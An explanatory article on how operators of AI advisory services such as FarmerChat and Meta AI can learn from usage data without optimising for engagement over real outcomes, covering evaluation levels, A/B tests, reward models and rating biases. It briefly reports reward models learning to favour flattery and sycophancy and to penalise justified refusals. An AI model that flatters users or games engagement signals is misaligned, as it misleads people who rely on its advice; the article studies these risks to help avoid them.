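# Adapting an AI advisory system from usage data without optimising for engagement over real-world outcomes

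## What an AI advisory system records and what it is meant to achieve

An AI advisory system is an AI assistant that people consult before deciding or acting. Some cover a single field, such as crop pests or household debt. General assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are also advisory systems when someone asks them whether to quit a job or see a doctor. The organisations that run these systems record what users do on them, which is called usage analytics, and change the systems in response.

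Most of these organisations want their advice to improve users' lives, for example by helping a crop survive, a debt shrink or an illness get treated. It is easier for them to measure engagement, meaning how much and how often people use the system, regardless of whether they benefit. An organisation that tunes its assistant to increase engagement can end up with a popular adviser whose users are no better off. The practical problem is how to learn from usage without making it the goal.

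### Two advisers and their records

FarmerChat, a service from the nonprofit Digital Green, gives farming advice. A farmer types or speaks a question, or sends a photo of a sick plant. According to *Farmer.Chat* (Singh, Wang'ombe and colleagues, 2024), the software then translates the question into English and searches a library of vetted material (training manuals, crop guides, tables of banned chemicals) for relevant passages. A large language model writes an answer from those passages, and the software translates it back into the farmer's language, with audio for people who do not read.

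Digital Green keeps full conversations, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, star ratings with optional comments, and counts of questions by topic and month. Each recorded behaviour is a usage signal. By September 2024, 8,805 users in Kenya had sent the service more than 225,500 questions. Pests and diseases were the most common topic, with a surge in the March and April growing season. The Center for Global Development's *Continuous Improvement Through Evaluation*, which Digital Green's chief executive co-wrote, reports that the service has since grown to around 1.6 million farmers in six countries and 16 million interactions.

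For general assistants, the best evidence on advice-seeking comes from a developer's own logs. For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic took a million conversations with Claude from March and April 2026 and filtered them to about 639,000 from unique users. In roughly 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, users asked what to do in their own lives. Three-quarters of these requests concerned health, careers, relationships or personal finance. Automatic classifiers sorted the transcripts by topic and graded Claude's replies. Anthropic acknowledges that the transcripts do not show what people did afterwards or whom they would have asked instead.

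### From answer to result

Advice helps only if the answer is accurate, the user understands it and acts on it, and the action makes things better. In *An Agronomist in Every Pocket*, Pethe (2026) imagines a Kenyan farmer who photographs her maize and gets a correct diagnosis of fall armyworm and a recommendation to spray. She understands the advice but cannot afford the spray, yet the conversation would look like a success in the service's logs.

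Logs contain material for judging whether the advice was accurate, and some hints about whether the user understood it. They contain almost nothing about what the user did next or what effect it had, unless the user comes back and reports it.

The system records each question and answer, but someone who knows the subject has to judge whether the answer is accurate. Singh and colleagues report that Farmer.Chat answered about 75 per cent of questions, but that figure includes incorrect answers. According to the Center for Global Development, extra training raised average recall, the share of correct responses that the model retrieved, from 0.26 to above 0.5 on one crop-advice benchmark. That is a big improvement, but the model may still miss close to half of the correct responses. Users also leave out details that an expert would need to judge an answer. One question in Farmer.Chat's logs reads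 only "Coffee spraying", and no expert could tell from that what the right answer would be for a particular field.

There is less evidence on whether users understand the replies. Digital Green scores its replies for readability by sentence length and syllable count, and most rate as fairly easy to read, but users in interviews still asked for simpler English and less arithmetic. Follow-up questions are weak evidence that a farmer has taken in the first answer, because in February 2024 the service began offering them as buttons, which take very little comprehension to tap. At peak periods these buttons produced over 45 per cent of all interactions.

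Farmers act on advice in the field, so the only way to learn what they did is to ask them or to go and look. 60 Decibels' *Digital Green Farmer.Chat Study* (2025) describes an unusually careful survey, in which the research firm phoned 450 Kenyan users of the app. Interviewers could see each farmer's recent questions but not the app's replies, and they asked what the farmer had done. Analysts then compared the reported actions with the app's recommendations. Nearly all the farmers remembered their last question, and two-thirds of those who did reported a concrete action or decision as a result. Of the actions, 49 per cent matched the recommendation fully or partly.

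Multiplying the two figures gives about one user in three who did something resembling the advice. In the same survey, seven in ten farmers said they had applied the app's recommendations in the past month. The first result concerns only the last question and the second a month of advice, so they are not fully comparable, but the gap suggests that farmers overstate how closely they follow advice. Some of the shortfall is unrelated to whether the advice persuades farmers, since Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services* notes that they sometimes cannot get the exact product recommended. Just over half of the 450 farmers had a university or polytechnic education, so those with less schooling may behave differently.

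People may follow an AI system's advice and still not benefit from it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most of them spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the first group said they had followed its advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. It had been slightly worse immediately after the conversation.

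Within the advice group, people who followed the advice felt better than people who did not. The same gap appeared among people who had picked up tips about their hobbies, so it does not show that the advice worked. Luettgau and colleagues suggest that people who are ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to improve anyway. They also found no clear link between how actively people took part in the conversation (turns, questions, objections) and whether they later followed the advice. The trial covered one short conversation per person, and a broad well-being score could miss a narrow benefit such as a better-written job application. Even with these limits, three-quarters of users reported acting on the advice and the well-being score did not change.

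### Four levels of evaluation

The Agency Fund, which funds development projects, devised a scheme that sorts these kinds of evidence into ordered levels. According to the Center for Global Development, the fund developed it from watching nonprofits build AI products in its accelerator programme. *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector*, by Abrol, Chia and colleagues, sets out an early version, and the Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026) gives a fuller one. The table matches the levels to the links between advice and result.

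| Level | Question | Link it bears on | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Accuracy | Experts' ideal answers, compared with the system's |
| Product | Does the product engage and retain users? | None directly | Logs of first use, return visits, session length |
| User | Does it change thoughts, feelings and behaviour? | Understanding, action | Surveys and interviews, alongside conversation data |
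| Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | Whether the action helps | Yields, income or health, against a comparison group |

Usage analytics belongs to the product level, the only level that corresponds to none of the links. Still, people have to use the app before they can benefit from it. Abrol and colleagues defend early product testing because a tool that fails to engage people will probably fail to change their incomes or their children's learning, and finding that out from logs is far cheaper than finding it out from a field trial. This is a good reason to doubt a service that people rarely use, but heavy use is weak evidence that a service helps. The Center for Global Development gives the example of an unhealthy eater who talks to a chatbot every day and goes on eating the same food.

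Usage can also rise for reasons unrelated to the advice. When a telephone company waived data charges for FarmerChat, questions went up by 31 per cent. The waiver may well have been good for poorer farmers, but the answers were no more accurate than before.

The wording of the second level has changed between versions. Abrol and colleagues ask whether people use the product as intended, while The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* asks whether the product facilitates meaningful interactions. The 2026 playbook's wording is "engage and retain users", which is the easiest of the three to compute and the least connected to people's welfare. Its minimum recipe for this level is to measure first use and repeated use, then test product changes against those two numbers. A team that followed these instructions and stopped at this level would be optimising for engagement.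 The playbook addresses this at the next level, where it asks for at least one early-warning indicator of harm and some external check that on-platform measures are connected to real outcomes.

### How usage data changes the assistant

Staff can act on usage data by hand, for instance by adding documents about a crop that farmers keep asking about. Most other changes rely on an experiment or further training.

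An A/B test is an experiment that randomly assigns users to one of two versions of a system and compares the results. Abrol and colleagues give the example of a farming coach with a chatty version and a concise one. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike in everything else, so the team can attribute any difference too large to be chance to the version. The test's usefulness depends on what the team measures. Comparing return visits shows which style brings more people back. The same experiment could compare crop losses, but someone would have to collect that data.

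A reward model is a second AI model that developers train to predict a rating or a behaviour. In the most common form, people compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, such that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). This chance is 50 per cent when the scores are equal and about 88 per cent when A scores two points higher. Developers can train a similar model on thumbs-up ratings or on whether the user returned the next day. The trained model can then score millions of answers that no person has read.

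Reinforcement learning uses those scores to train the assistant. The assistant produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the assistant's internal parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. If the scores are based on thumbs-up ratings, many rounds of this move the assistant towards answers people like, but the training procedure includes no check on whether those answers also help.

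A proxy is a measure that stands in for something harder to obtain, and Goodhart's law describes the risk of steering by one. It is named after Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in *Problems of Monetary Management* in 1975, when he was an adviser at the Bank of England. Statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy had held for years, then broke down when policymakers tried to use them as controls. Goodhart remarked, half in jest, that any such regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about audits of British universities, gave the version most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law can operate in several ways, but the basic worry for an advisory system is that return visits might track good advice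 quite well until someone tries to increase them.

### An invented example: pest advice for 20,000 farmers

A hypothetical chat service advises 20,000 smallholder farmers on pests. A farmer describes the damage and gets a diagnosis and a treatment. The service logs sessions, questions, ratings and return visits, but not whether the pest problem was resolved, which is the outcome it is meant to achieve. That becomes clear only weeks later, when the insects have died off or spread, and staff have to phone the farmers to find out.

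Suppose the team tries a friendlier style of reply on half of 20,000 farmers. Within a week it knows which farmers in each group came back. If the return rate is around 60 per cent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about 1.4 percentage points, so the team could distinguish a two-point rise in returns from chance.

To find out whether the pest problems were resolved, the team waits a month and phones 500 farmers, 250 from each group. If about 60 per cent say the problem was resolved, the same formula gives a margin of 8.6 points. The phone survey would most likely miss a four-point fall in the share of problems resolved if the friendlier replies were also vaguer about dosage. Across 20,000 farmers with one infestation each, that fall would leave 800 more infestations unresolved, yet the team would still have good statistical grounds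 for calling the new style an improvement.

Real services face the same imbalance on a larger scale. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* (Abate, 2025) registers a randomised trial of FarmerChat in 600 villages in Nakuru County, Kenya. The researchers assign whole villages because farmers pass advice on; 79 per cent of the users whom 60 Decibels interviewed had done so in the previous month. The trial's primary outcomes are use of advisory services, knowledge and adoption of good practices, and farmers' ability to make decisions. Yields and income are secondary. The Center for Global Development recommends testing one frozen version or a small number of versions to keep such a trial interpretable, so users may have moved on to a different version by the time the results are in. FarmerChat logs every user's questions on the day they are asked, while the Nakuru trial, which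 began in September 2025, plans for 3,000 observations over two growing seasons and ends in March 2027.

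## Reading the usage data: what each signal shows and hides

A usage signal records what a user did, and the team has to work out why. A farmer may send a second message because a good answer made them want to know more, or because the first answer left out something they needed, and the log entry would look the same in both cases. The table lists signals that a chat service can collect, with a favourable and an unfavourable explanation for each.

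| Signal | Who leaves it | A good cause | A bad cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing the chat | Anyone who sends another message | The answer was worth building on | The answer left out something essential |
| Returning another day | People with a new problem, or an old one that persists | The last advice worked | The last advice failed |
| Long session | People with time and mobile data to spare | A complicated problem needed working through | The replies were confusing or padded |
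| Repeated question | People who noticed a fault and still have patience | They wanted to check before an expensive step | The first answer was wrong or unclear |
| Thumbs up | People who choose to rate | The advice was sound and they could tell | The reply agreed with them |
| Emoji reaction | A tiny minority, often in emotional chats | Real gratitude | A warm goodbye, whatever came before it |
| Choice between two answers | Users willing to read both, or hired raters | The winner was more accurate | The winner was longer or more confident |
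| Label from a language model | Nobody: software applies it to transcripts | It finds complaints from people who never rate | It mistakes politeness for satisfaction |

### Continuing, returning and asking again

Meta runs AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) counts a user as continuing if they send another message within ten minutes of the reply, and treats this as a sign that the content was engaging and satisfactory. That is reasonable for a character built to entertain, because the conversation is the product, but it suits an adviser less well. A farmer who reads "check the underside of the leaves for eggs", walks to the field and comes back forty minutes later has done what a good adviser would want, yet the ten-minute rule counts the farmer as not continuing.

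Time limits distort counts of returns too. Microsoft's search engine Bing ends a session after 30 minutes of inactivity (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012, *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*). Under that rule, the same farmer's single consultation would count as two sessions. Before reading any count, a team should write down its own time limits and work out which ordinary uses those limits misclassify.

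Averages can also rise because people leave. Meta's measure of engagement "depth" is the average amount of use among people who used the service at all during the test. Suppose five farmers send ten messages each and five send two, for an average of six. If a bad change drives away the second five, the average among those who remain is ten, although nobody is sending more messages. Nie and colleagues also report "breadth", which averages how regularly people are active across everyone assigned to a version, including those who never use it. Breadth would fall in this case, whereas depth alone would make the change look like a success.

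Repeated questions are more informative than most signals because they include the user's own words. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections of chatbot logs. They looked for praise and for four kinds of negative feedback: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error without correcting it, pointing out an error and correcting it, and asking for something missing. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, and praise was rare, so a large part of a long chat may be the user trying to fix unsatisfactory answers.

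Researchers disagree about how to classify some of these messages. *WildReward* (2026), which draws on one of the same collections, treats relevant follow-up questions as implicit praise. It also reclassifies about 12,310 ambiguous messages as positive because they resemble a nearby message in which the user was positive, which enlarges the positive category by 29 per cent. A farmer might ask, "how much per litre?" Liu and colleagues would count this as negative feedback if the first answer should have included the dose, but *WildReward* could treat it as a sign of active interest. Someone has to read the first answer to decide, so counting follow-up questions is not enough.

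### The Bing bug

Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in a Bing experiment that gave users very poor search results but improved two of the company's main measures. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 per cent because people had to search again to find what they wanted. Revenue per user rose by more than 30 per cent because people clicked on more advertisements, which had become more useful relative to the results. Both measures fed into long-term goals set by Bing's executives, so a team following them mechanically would have shipped the bug.

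To see what had gone wrong, Kohavi and colleagues split the monthly number of queries into three factors:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

An A/B test fixes the number of users in each group, which leaves sessions per user and queries per session to compare. Kohavi and colleagues argue that sessions per user should go up, because satisfied people come back. Queries per session should go down as long as people complete their task, because a good search engine finds the answer quickly. They add that long sessions may indicate frustration. A fall in queries per session can also mean that people gave up, which is why task completion matters.

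Under their definition of a distinct query, if a user enters the same query twice in a row within half an hour, it counts once. This avoids double-counting, but it also deletes some of the clearest evidence that an answer failed. An advisory service that removes duplicates should keep a separate count of them.

The invented pest service can run the same calculation. Suppose its 20,000 farmers try two versions for a month, half on each. On version A, the average farmer opens 4 sessions and asks 2 questions in each, or 8 in total. On version B, the average farmer opens 3.8 sessions and asks 3 questions in each, or 11.4 in total. Version B's total is 42.5 per cent higher, and a dashboard showing only this figure would make B look like a clear success.

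B's first answer names the pesticide but omits the dose, so farmers have to ask for it. The first warning comes from splitting the total, which shows that questions per session rose by 50 per cent while sessions per farmer fell by 0.2, or 5 per cent. If the standard deviation is 3 sessions, the margin of error on the difference between two groups of 10,000 farmers is 1.96 × 3 × √(2 / 10,000), or about 0.08 sessions, so the fall is unlikely to be chance.

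The team cannot tell from the split why questions per session rose, because they would also have risen if B had added tappable follow-up buttons like FarmerChat's. The quickest way to find out is to read a sample of the second questions from each version, which takes an afternoon. If 60 out of 100 on B are about the dose, compared with 5 out of 100 on A, that explains the rise.

Bing's rule about sessions needs care outside search. People have new things to search for every day and can easily switch to a rival, so returning is fairly good evidence that they were satisfied. A farmer with one infestation a season has less reason to return once it is under control. For a few weeks, a version that solved no problems might therefore get more sessions per farmer than one that solved every problem at the first attempt.

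Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user, but they had no good way to identify tasks. A pest adviser can identify them more easily. A second visit about the same pest on the same crop within three weeks probably belongs to the first task, while a question about a different crop starts a new one. Users who return for the same task should get a phone call.

Bing used a combined criterion rather than a single metric. Kohavi, Tang and Xu's textbook *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020) describes how it weighs revenue against sessions per user and several other measures of users' experience.

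### Thumbs, hearts and choices between answers

Very few users give ratings, and they do so at particular moments. This weakens ratings as evidence, although they look more trustworthy than behaviour because they express the user's opinion.

Users of Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* that about 0.1 per cent of the assistant's messages received one. At that rate, FarmerChat's first 225,500 questions in Kenya would have produced about 225 hearts, spread across all the crops and pests farmers asked about. On Meta AI, the hearts clustered in conversations where people were bonding with the AI, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. Users often left them to end a chat in a friendly way, and messages containing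 "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one.

Han and colleagues trained a model on a million examples to predict which replies would receive a heart. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that had not, it ranked them correctly about 85 per cent of the time. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. In their manual review, the factual answers that received hearts were ones users perceived as correct, which may explain this weakness. Someone asking for advice often lacks the knowledge to tell whether it is correct, so a confident mistake can receive a heart as easily as a correct answer.

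The same model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom react warmly to being turned down. *WildReward* reports the same problem with negative feedback. Liu and colleagues found the reverse: some users praised a chatbot for answering requests it should have refused. Refusals made up less than 3 per cent of the replies they sampled, so this probably has little effect on an overall satisfaction figure, but it could matter a good deal for a single topic. For example, if a farmer asks how to apply a banned pesticide, a refusal may be the best reply in the log and still be rated among the worst.

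Meta chose hearts because they had the strongest positive association with retention. Han and colleagues compared people's reactions with whether they were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day, adjusting for differences such as how many messages they sent on that first day. Thumbs-up had a weaker positive association, and thumbs-down had a negative one. These results link one usage signal to another, not to real-world outcomes. They are also incomplete evidence about retention, because enthusiastic people may both give more hearts and keep using the app, whatever the quality of any single reply.

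Nie and colleagues list four biases they found in thumbs ratings from Meta's character chats. For example, users often gave no thumbs-up to a character's clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-up scored long answers above clarifying questions. This is a serious problem for an advisory system, because when a farmer's entire message is "Coffee spraying", as in FarmerChat's logs, the system should ask what is wrong with the coffee.

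Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where phrases such as "thank you" and "have a good night" are common, so the models learned to reward flattery. Nie and colleagues link this to the sycophancy (pleasing users at the expense of accuracy) that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

The third bias comes from differences between topics. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied so much from one use to another that a model could score well by recognising the topic and ignoring the quality of the reply. People reading a dashboard can make a similar mistake. Suppose 90 per cent of ratings on planting dates are positive, compared with 60 per cent of ratings on pests. If pests account for 30 per cent of all ratings, the overall figure is 81 per cent. If their share rises to 60 per cent in the pest season, the overall figure drops to 72 per cent, even though the answers are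 no worse. A team that had just released a new version would probably blame the release for the drop.

Finally, Meta's models relied too much on the mood of earlier messages. A user's mood beforehand may lead them to rate a reply too high or too low. For example, someone who arrives angry about a dead crop may mark down a good reply. Because of these biases, Nie and colleagues judged the models unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning.

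Head-to-head choices avoid some of this, since the same person judges both answers to the same question in the same mood. On Chatbot Arena, a website that supplied one of the collections Liu and colleagues studied, visitors ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and rank them. But many visitors come to test the models, and their conversations are shorter and contain more odd cases than everyday use. Some of the praise in that collection came from people encouraging a model to help with something harmful.

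Hired raters can make the same kind of comparison, and Meta relied on them more heavily than on users' reactions. But a single rater's choices can be too noisy to show that a model has improved. Nie and colleagues had three people judge which reply in each pair was more engaging, then trained models to predict their choices. The trained models that scored each reply separately predicted a randomly picked rater's choice 59 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 59 per cent for the untrained baseline. On pairs where all three raters agreed, the trained models were right about 71 per cent of the time and the baseline 67 per cent.

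Meta also filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that its models would not learn to reward those features. In an advisory service, users and raters also choose between replies before anyone has tried the advice, a problem that no filter solves.

### What opened panels reveal in a counselling tool

Some advisory systems work through a professional, and their logs record which features the professional opens. CAIA, a German system, reads emails between a counsellor and a client and displays summaries and suggestions in panels beside the correspondence. *CAIA in Practice* (Steigerwald, Bienlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a four-week trial with 34 counsellors, in which trained students played the clients. The 31 counsellors who accepted tracking opened panels 1,128 times.

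The most-opened panel, with 190 openings, was Methodological Suggestions, which proposes next steps for the counselling. Hypotheses, which offers interpretations of the client's relationships, came second with 178. The counsellors' written comments give a different ranking.

| Panel | Share of openings | Positive comments | Negative comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methodological Suggestions | 16.8% | 8 | 5 |
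| Hypotheses | 15.8% | 3 | 7 |
| Counselling History | 15.0% | 5 | 1 |
| Counselling Brief | 13.1% | 5 | 4 |
| Current Situation Overview | 12.7% | 3 | 2 |
| Social Network Graph | 11.7% | 1 | 14 |

Counsellors opened the Social Network Graph, a diagram of the people in the client's life, only slightly less often than the Current Situation Overview, but they complained that it gave people the wrong roles and showed the same institution twice. The total number of openings hid these faults. The trend over time was more informative, since counsellors used the graph less as the cases went on. The log also shows them going straight from the graph to the notes panel, where they were writing their complaints.

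Steigerwald and colleagues view the Hypotheses panel more favourably. They suggest that it prompted useful reflection even in counsellors who found it superficial, and note that counsellors moved back and forth between it and the facts of the case. They may be right, but counsellors would also have done this if they were checking doubtful claims, and ten comments are too few to show which explanation is correct.

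Two features of the study inflate the counts. The counsellors were told to explore the tools, and they mostly opened the panels in the order they were listed on screen, which means that many openings reflect the layout. The layout does not explain why two panels were opened most often, since both come late in the list. Time spent with a panel open is no more reliable as a measure. Counsellors had a panel open in 53 per cent of the sessions in which they were typing a reply, but that figure would include a counsellor who glanced at a panel, disliked it and started writing with it still open.

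Usage logs can also make a feature look unused when people rely on it. CAIA writes a subject line for each case and displays it automatically, so the logs would show no openings even if every counsellor read it every day. And with students as clients, logging could not show whether the counselling helped. Steigerwald and colleagues say they studied professional acceptance, not effectiveness.

### Having a language model read the transcripts

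Most users never rate anything, so teams increasingly ask a language model to read each conversation and give it a label such as "satisfied", "frustrated" or "resolved". This covers all users, including those who leave without commenting. The labels' reliability depends heavily on what the model has to judge and whose judgment they are checked against.

Models are good at predicting how another reader would rate a conversation. In *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026), AI agents handled shopping and airline requests from simulated customers, and three people rated 150 of the transcripts for satisfaction. Ratings from two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, correlated with the panel's at 0.85 and 0.83, about as closely as the human raters agreed with one another.

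The panel's ratings were almost unrelated to whether the customer got what they came for. An automated check, based mainly on the final state of the shop's or airline's database, determined whether each task had succeeded. Of the conversations that the panel rated as satisfactory, 57.5 per cent had failed, almost the same as the failure rate of the whole sample (57.3 per cent), which included many failures by design. A satisfactory rating therefore did not help predict success, and neither did ratings of clarity, helpfulness or whether the customer would return. In one set of deliberately impaired agents, the panel gave its highest ratings to a variant whose conversations broke off before the task was done.

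These raters were onlookers and the customers were software, so nobody in the experiment found out later that a refund had never arrived. Real users might have been harsher. But early ratings from real users also miss outcomes, because users give them before they know how the advice turns out.

A model given more evidence did better. Bodhwani and colleagues showed it the customer's goal and the agent's actions in the database, then asked whether the problem had been resolved. Of the conversations it judged resolved, 20 per cent had failed, compared with 40 per cent of all conversations in that test. But when two agents' success rates differed by less than ten percentage points, it still ranked the worse one higher 31 per cent of the time, and an A/B test usually compares two versions about that close. A pest adviser also has no database recording whether the insects died, so even this improvement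 may not be possible there.

Other studies fit the same division between onlookers and users. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a model scored satisfaction in programming chats, and human reviewers agreed with its scores in over 87 per cent of cases. The reviewers looked for thanks and complaints in the text, which the model could also see. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people judged which of two conversations a user would find more satisfying. They agreed with the models 59 per cent of the time and with each other only 47 per cent, partly because people often called a tie and the models rarely did.

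Models did much worse when the answers came from people who had used the product. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested whether four models could predict which parts of a personalised research report its reader would dislike. None did better than always guessing the more common answer. Models can also fail to match outside raters. In a healthcare chatbot evaluation in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), models gave nearly everything top marks, and their scores correlated with those of human annotators at only about 0.13.

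Models give better ratings when asked narrower questions. *LLM-Rubric* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.2 with human judges when a model rated overall satisfaction directly. Asking it about eight more specific qualities first, then calibrating the answers to individual judges, reduced the error to about half that of always guessing the average. Models are also fairly dependable when they describe what a reply does rather than how the user feels. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), model ratings of flattery and agreement across 10,019 conversations tracked human ratings on a sample. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), models labelled whether emotional-support replies soothed, reframed or endorsed what the user said, and their labels agreed substantially with those of clinically trained experts. "Does this reply state a dose?" is also a question about what a reply does, and asking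 it would have exposed the fault in version B of the invented pest service on the first day.

Even finding complaints in a transcript can be hard. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find the messages that contained feedback. It found 36 per cent of them, and 61 per cent of the messages it flagged did contain feedback. Newer models may well do better, but a team has to check its own labeller against hand-labelled messages.

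It should also run the labeller twice. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, had three models score 15 call-centre conversations on 213 measures, including engagement and emotion, and repeated each run four times on the same material. They called a measure excellent if at least 90% of the variation in its scores came from differences between parts of the calls rather than between runs. Only 31 of the 213 measures were excellent in all three models on single runs, and the models gave nearly the same values on just 9 of those.

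Averaging the four runs raised the number of excellent measures to 89, and 19 of those had nearly the same values across the models. Averages are therefore safer than individual scores, and a system that changes its tone because of a single "frustrated" score may be reacting to noise. Switching to a different labelling model can also move the average. If measured frustration falls in the week of the switch, the team should relabel some old conversations with the new model before concluding that users are less frustrated.

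### What staff and hired raters miss

Despite these faults, live usage reveals problems that nobody in the office thought to test. Meta's characters sometimes answered Hindi speakers in English or added unrequested translations. Nie and colleagues report that the characters got the language wrong on 75 per cent of a set of difficult test examples. The model that Meta had trained on raters' preferences also favoured English replies to Hindi messages, so more of the same ratings would not have fixed the problem. The team had to build training data from the failures in live traffic and collect new comparisons aimed at the problem. The error rate on the difficult examples then fell to 1.5 per cent.

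Han and colleagues argue more broadly for learning from users, because hired raters follow guidelines that researchers wrote, and their priorities can differ from those of the people the product serves. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* provides some evidence for this, since its interviews with real users revealed problems that the earlier offline evaluation had missed. And Meta's heart-predicting model forecast how the rate of hearts would change across ten versions of the assistant with a correlation of 0.95, so users' past reactions predict their future ones very well.

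That correlation would be just as high if hearts had no connection with good advice. But users are the best judges of whether they understood the reply, whether it was in their language and whether it suggested a product they could buy. An agronomist is a better judge of whether the diagnosis was right, so a team will learn more from both groups by asking each about what it knows.

Finding these faults usually means breaking the data down by group. Suppose 2 per cent of the invented service's farmers write in a minority language, a new version answers them in the wrong language, and they all stop using it. If 60 per cent of the other farmers return, as before, the overall return rate drops from 60 to 58.8 per cent. With 10,000 farmers on each version, the margin of error is about 1.4 points, so the team would attribute the drop to chance. A table of return rates by language would show a rate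 of zero for the minority-language farmers.

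## Testing whether usage tracks real-world outcomes

A team can interpret a usage signal correctly without knowing whether it tracks real-world outcomes. The team behind the invented pest service might establish that farmers return because they like its replies, but it would still have to find out whether a version that brings more farmers back also helps clear more infestations. The team would need outcome data from at least some users, and a comparison that separates the effect of the service from differences between the people who use it.

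### Comparing users with each other

The cheapest check is to phone a sample of farmers, ask whether their pests have gone, and see whether those who returned to the service did better than those who did not. A positive result is weak evidence, because heavy users of a service differ from light users in other ways.

Suppose half of the service's 20,000 farmers can easily afford pesticide and half cannot. Of the better-off farmers, 80 per cent return to the service and 80 per cent get rid of their pests. Of the poorer farmers, 40 per cent return and 40 per cent get rid of their pests. Within each group, returning makes no difference to whether a farmer gets rid of the pests. In total, 8,000 better-off and 4,000 poorer farmers return, and 8,000 of these 12,000 (67 per cent) get rid of their pests. Of the 8,000 who do not return, 4,000 (50 per cent) get rid of theirs. The team would see a gap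 of 17 points in favour of returning, caused entirely by the difference in wealth between the two groups.

Money is a confounder in this example because it affects both the proxy and the outcome. Comparing farmers with similar incomes would remove the gap, but the team can adjust only for differences it has recorded. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who broadly expected this kind of bias on their own platforms. People with more free time, for instance, use a service more both now and later. One case the paper cites is a 21-month experiment at Pandora, an internet radio company, that varied how many advertisements people heard. Estimates of the long-term effect that ignored the random assignment were often biased, even with detailed adjustments, and some got its direction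 wrong.

The outcome may also cause the usage. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Farmers whose pests are spreading also have more reason to return to an advisory service, so a helpful service could look harmful in a comparison of heavy and light users.

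### Comparing past experiments

The team's own A/B tests provide a better check. Each test measures the change in both usage and the outcome, and because the team assigns versions at random, differences in users' wealth or enthusiasm should not bias either measurement. If the versions that raised usage most also improved outcomes most, usage is a useful guide. Suppose the pest service has followed up with enough farmers to measure both changes accurately in four tests.

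| Change tested | Farmers returning | Pest problems resolved |
|---|---|---|
| Photos of pests in replies | +3 points | +4 points |
| Weekly reminder messages | +6 points | 0 |
| Friendlier style | +10 points | −4 points |
| A question about crop stage before answering | −2 points | +5 points |

A team that chose changes by return visits would launch the friendlier style first and drop the question about crop stage, even though that question did the most good. Yet in each of these tests, the farmers who returned might have had healthier crops than those who did not.

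Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades when they judge a treatment by a surrogate, a measure that stands in for a later outcome. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) describes one candidate, "pathological complete response", in breast cancer patients who take drugs before surgery. It means that no invasive cancer remains in the tissue the surgeon removes. Patients with this response had a 56 per cent lower rate of relapse, death and similar events than patients without it. But across 12 randomised trials with 11,955 patients, a treatment's effect on the response rate explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on those later events.

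One reason is confounding, since patients with less dangerous tumours tend to do well on both measures. Another is that doctors may give stronger treatment to patients without a complete response. If that treatment works, a drug with a lower response rate can end up with the same survival as one with a higher rate. An advisory service would create the same effect if its staff phoned every farmer who failed to return.

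Surrogates can also pass the test. Across eight trials in early HER2-positive breast cancer, treatments' effects on survival without relapse explained 85 per cent of the variation in their effects on overall survival. Buyse and colleagues estimate that using this surrogate could halve the time a trial takes.

Few organisations have enough long experiments to do this well. Estimating a formula that combines five usage signals requires at least five long experiments. Sigerson and colleagues also report that teams tend to stop tests with very large effects early, so the tests that run long are unrepresentative.

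Chance can also create a relationship between usage and outcomes where none exists. If one group in a test happens to contain slightly more well-off farmers, it will show both more return visits and more resolved problems, even if the two versions are identical. Over many small tests, these imbalances make usage and outcomes appear to rise together. One remedy is to split each experiment's users randomly in half, then measure the change in usage in one half and the change in outcomes in the other. Chance imbalances in one half are unrelated to those in the other, so only real effects produce a consistent correlation.

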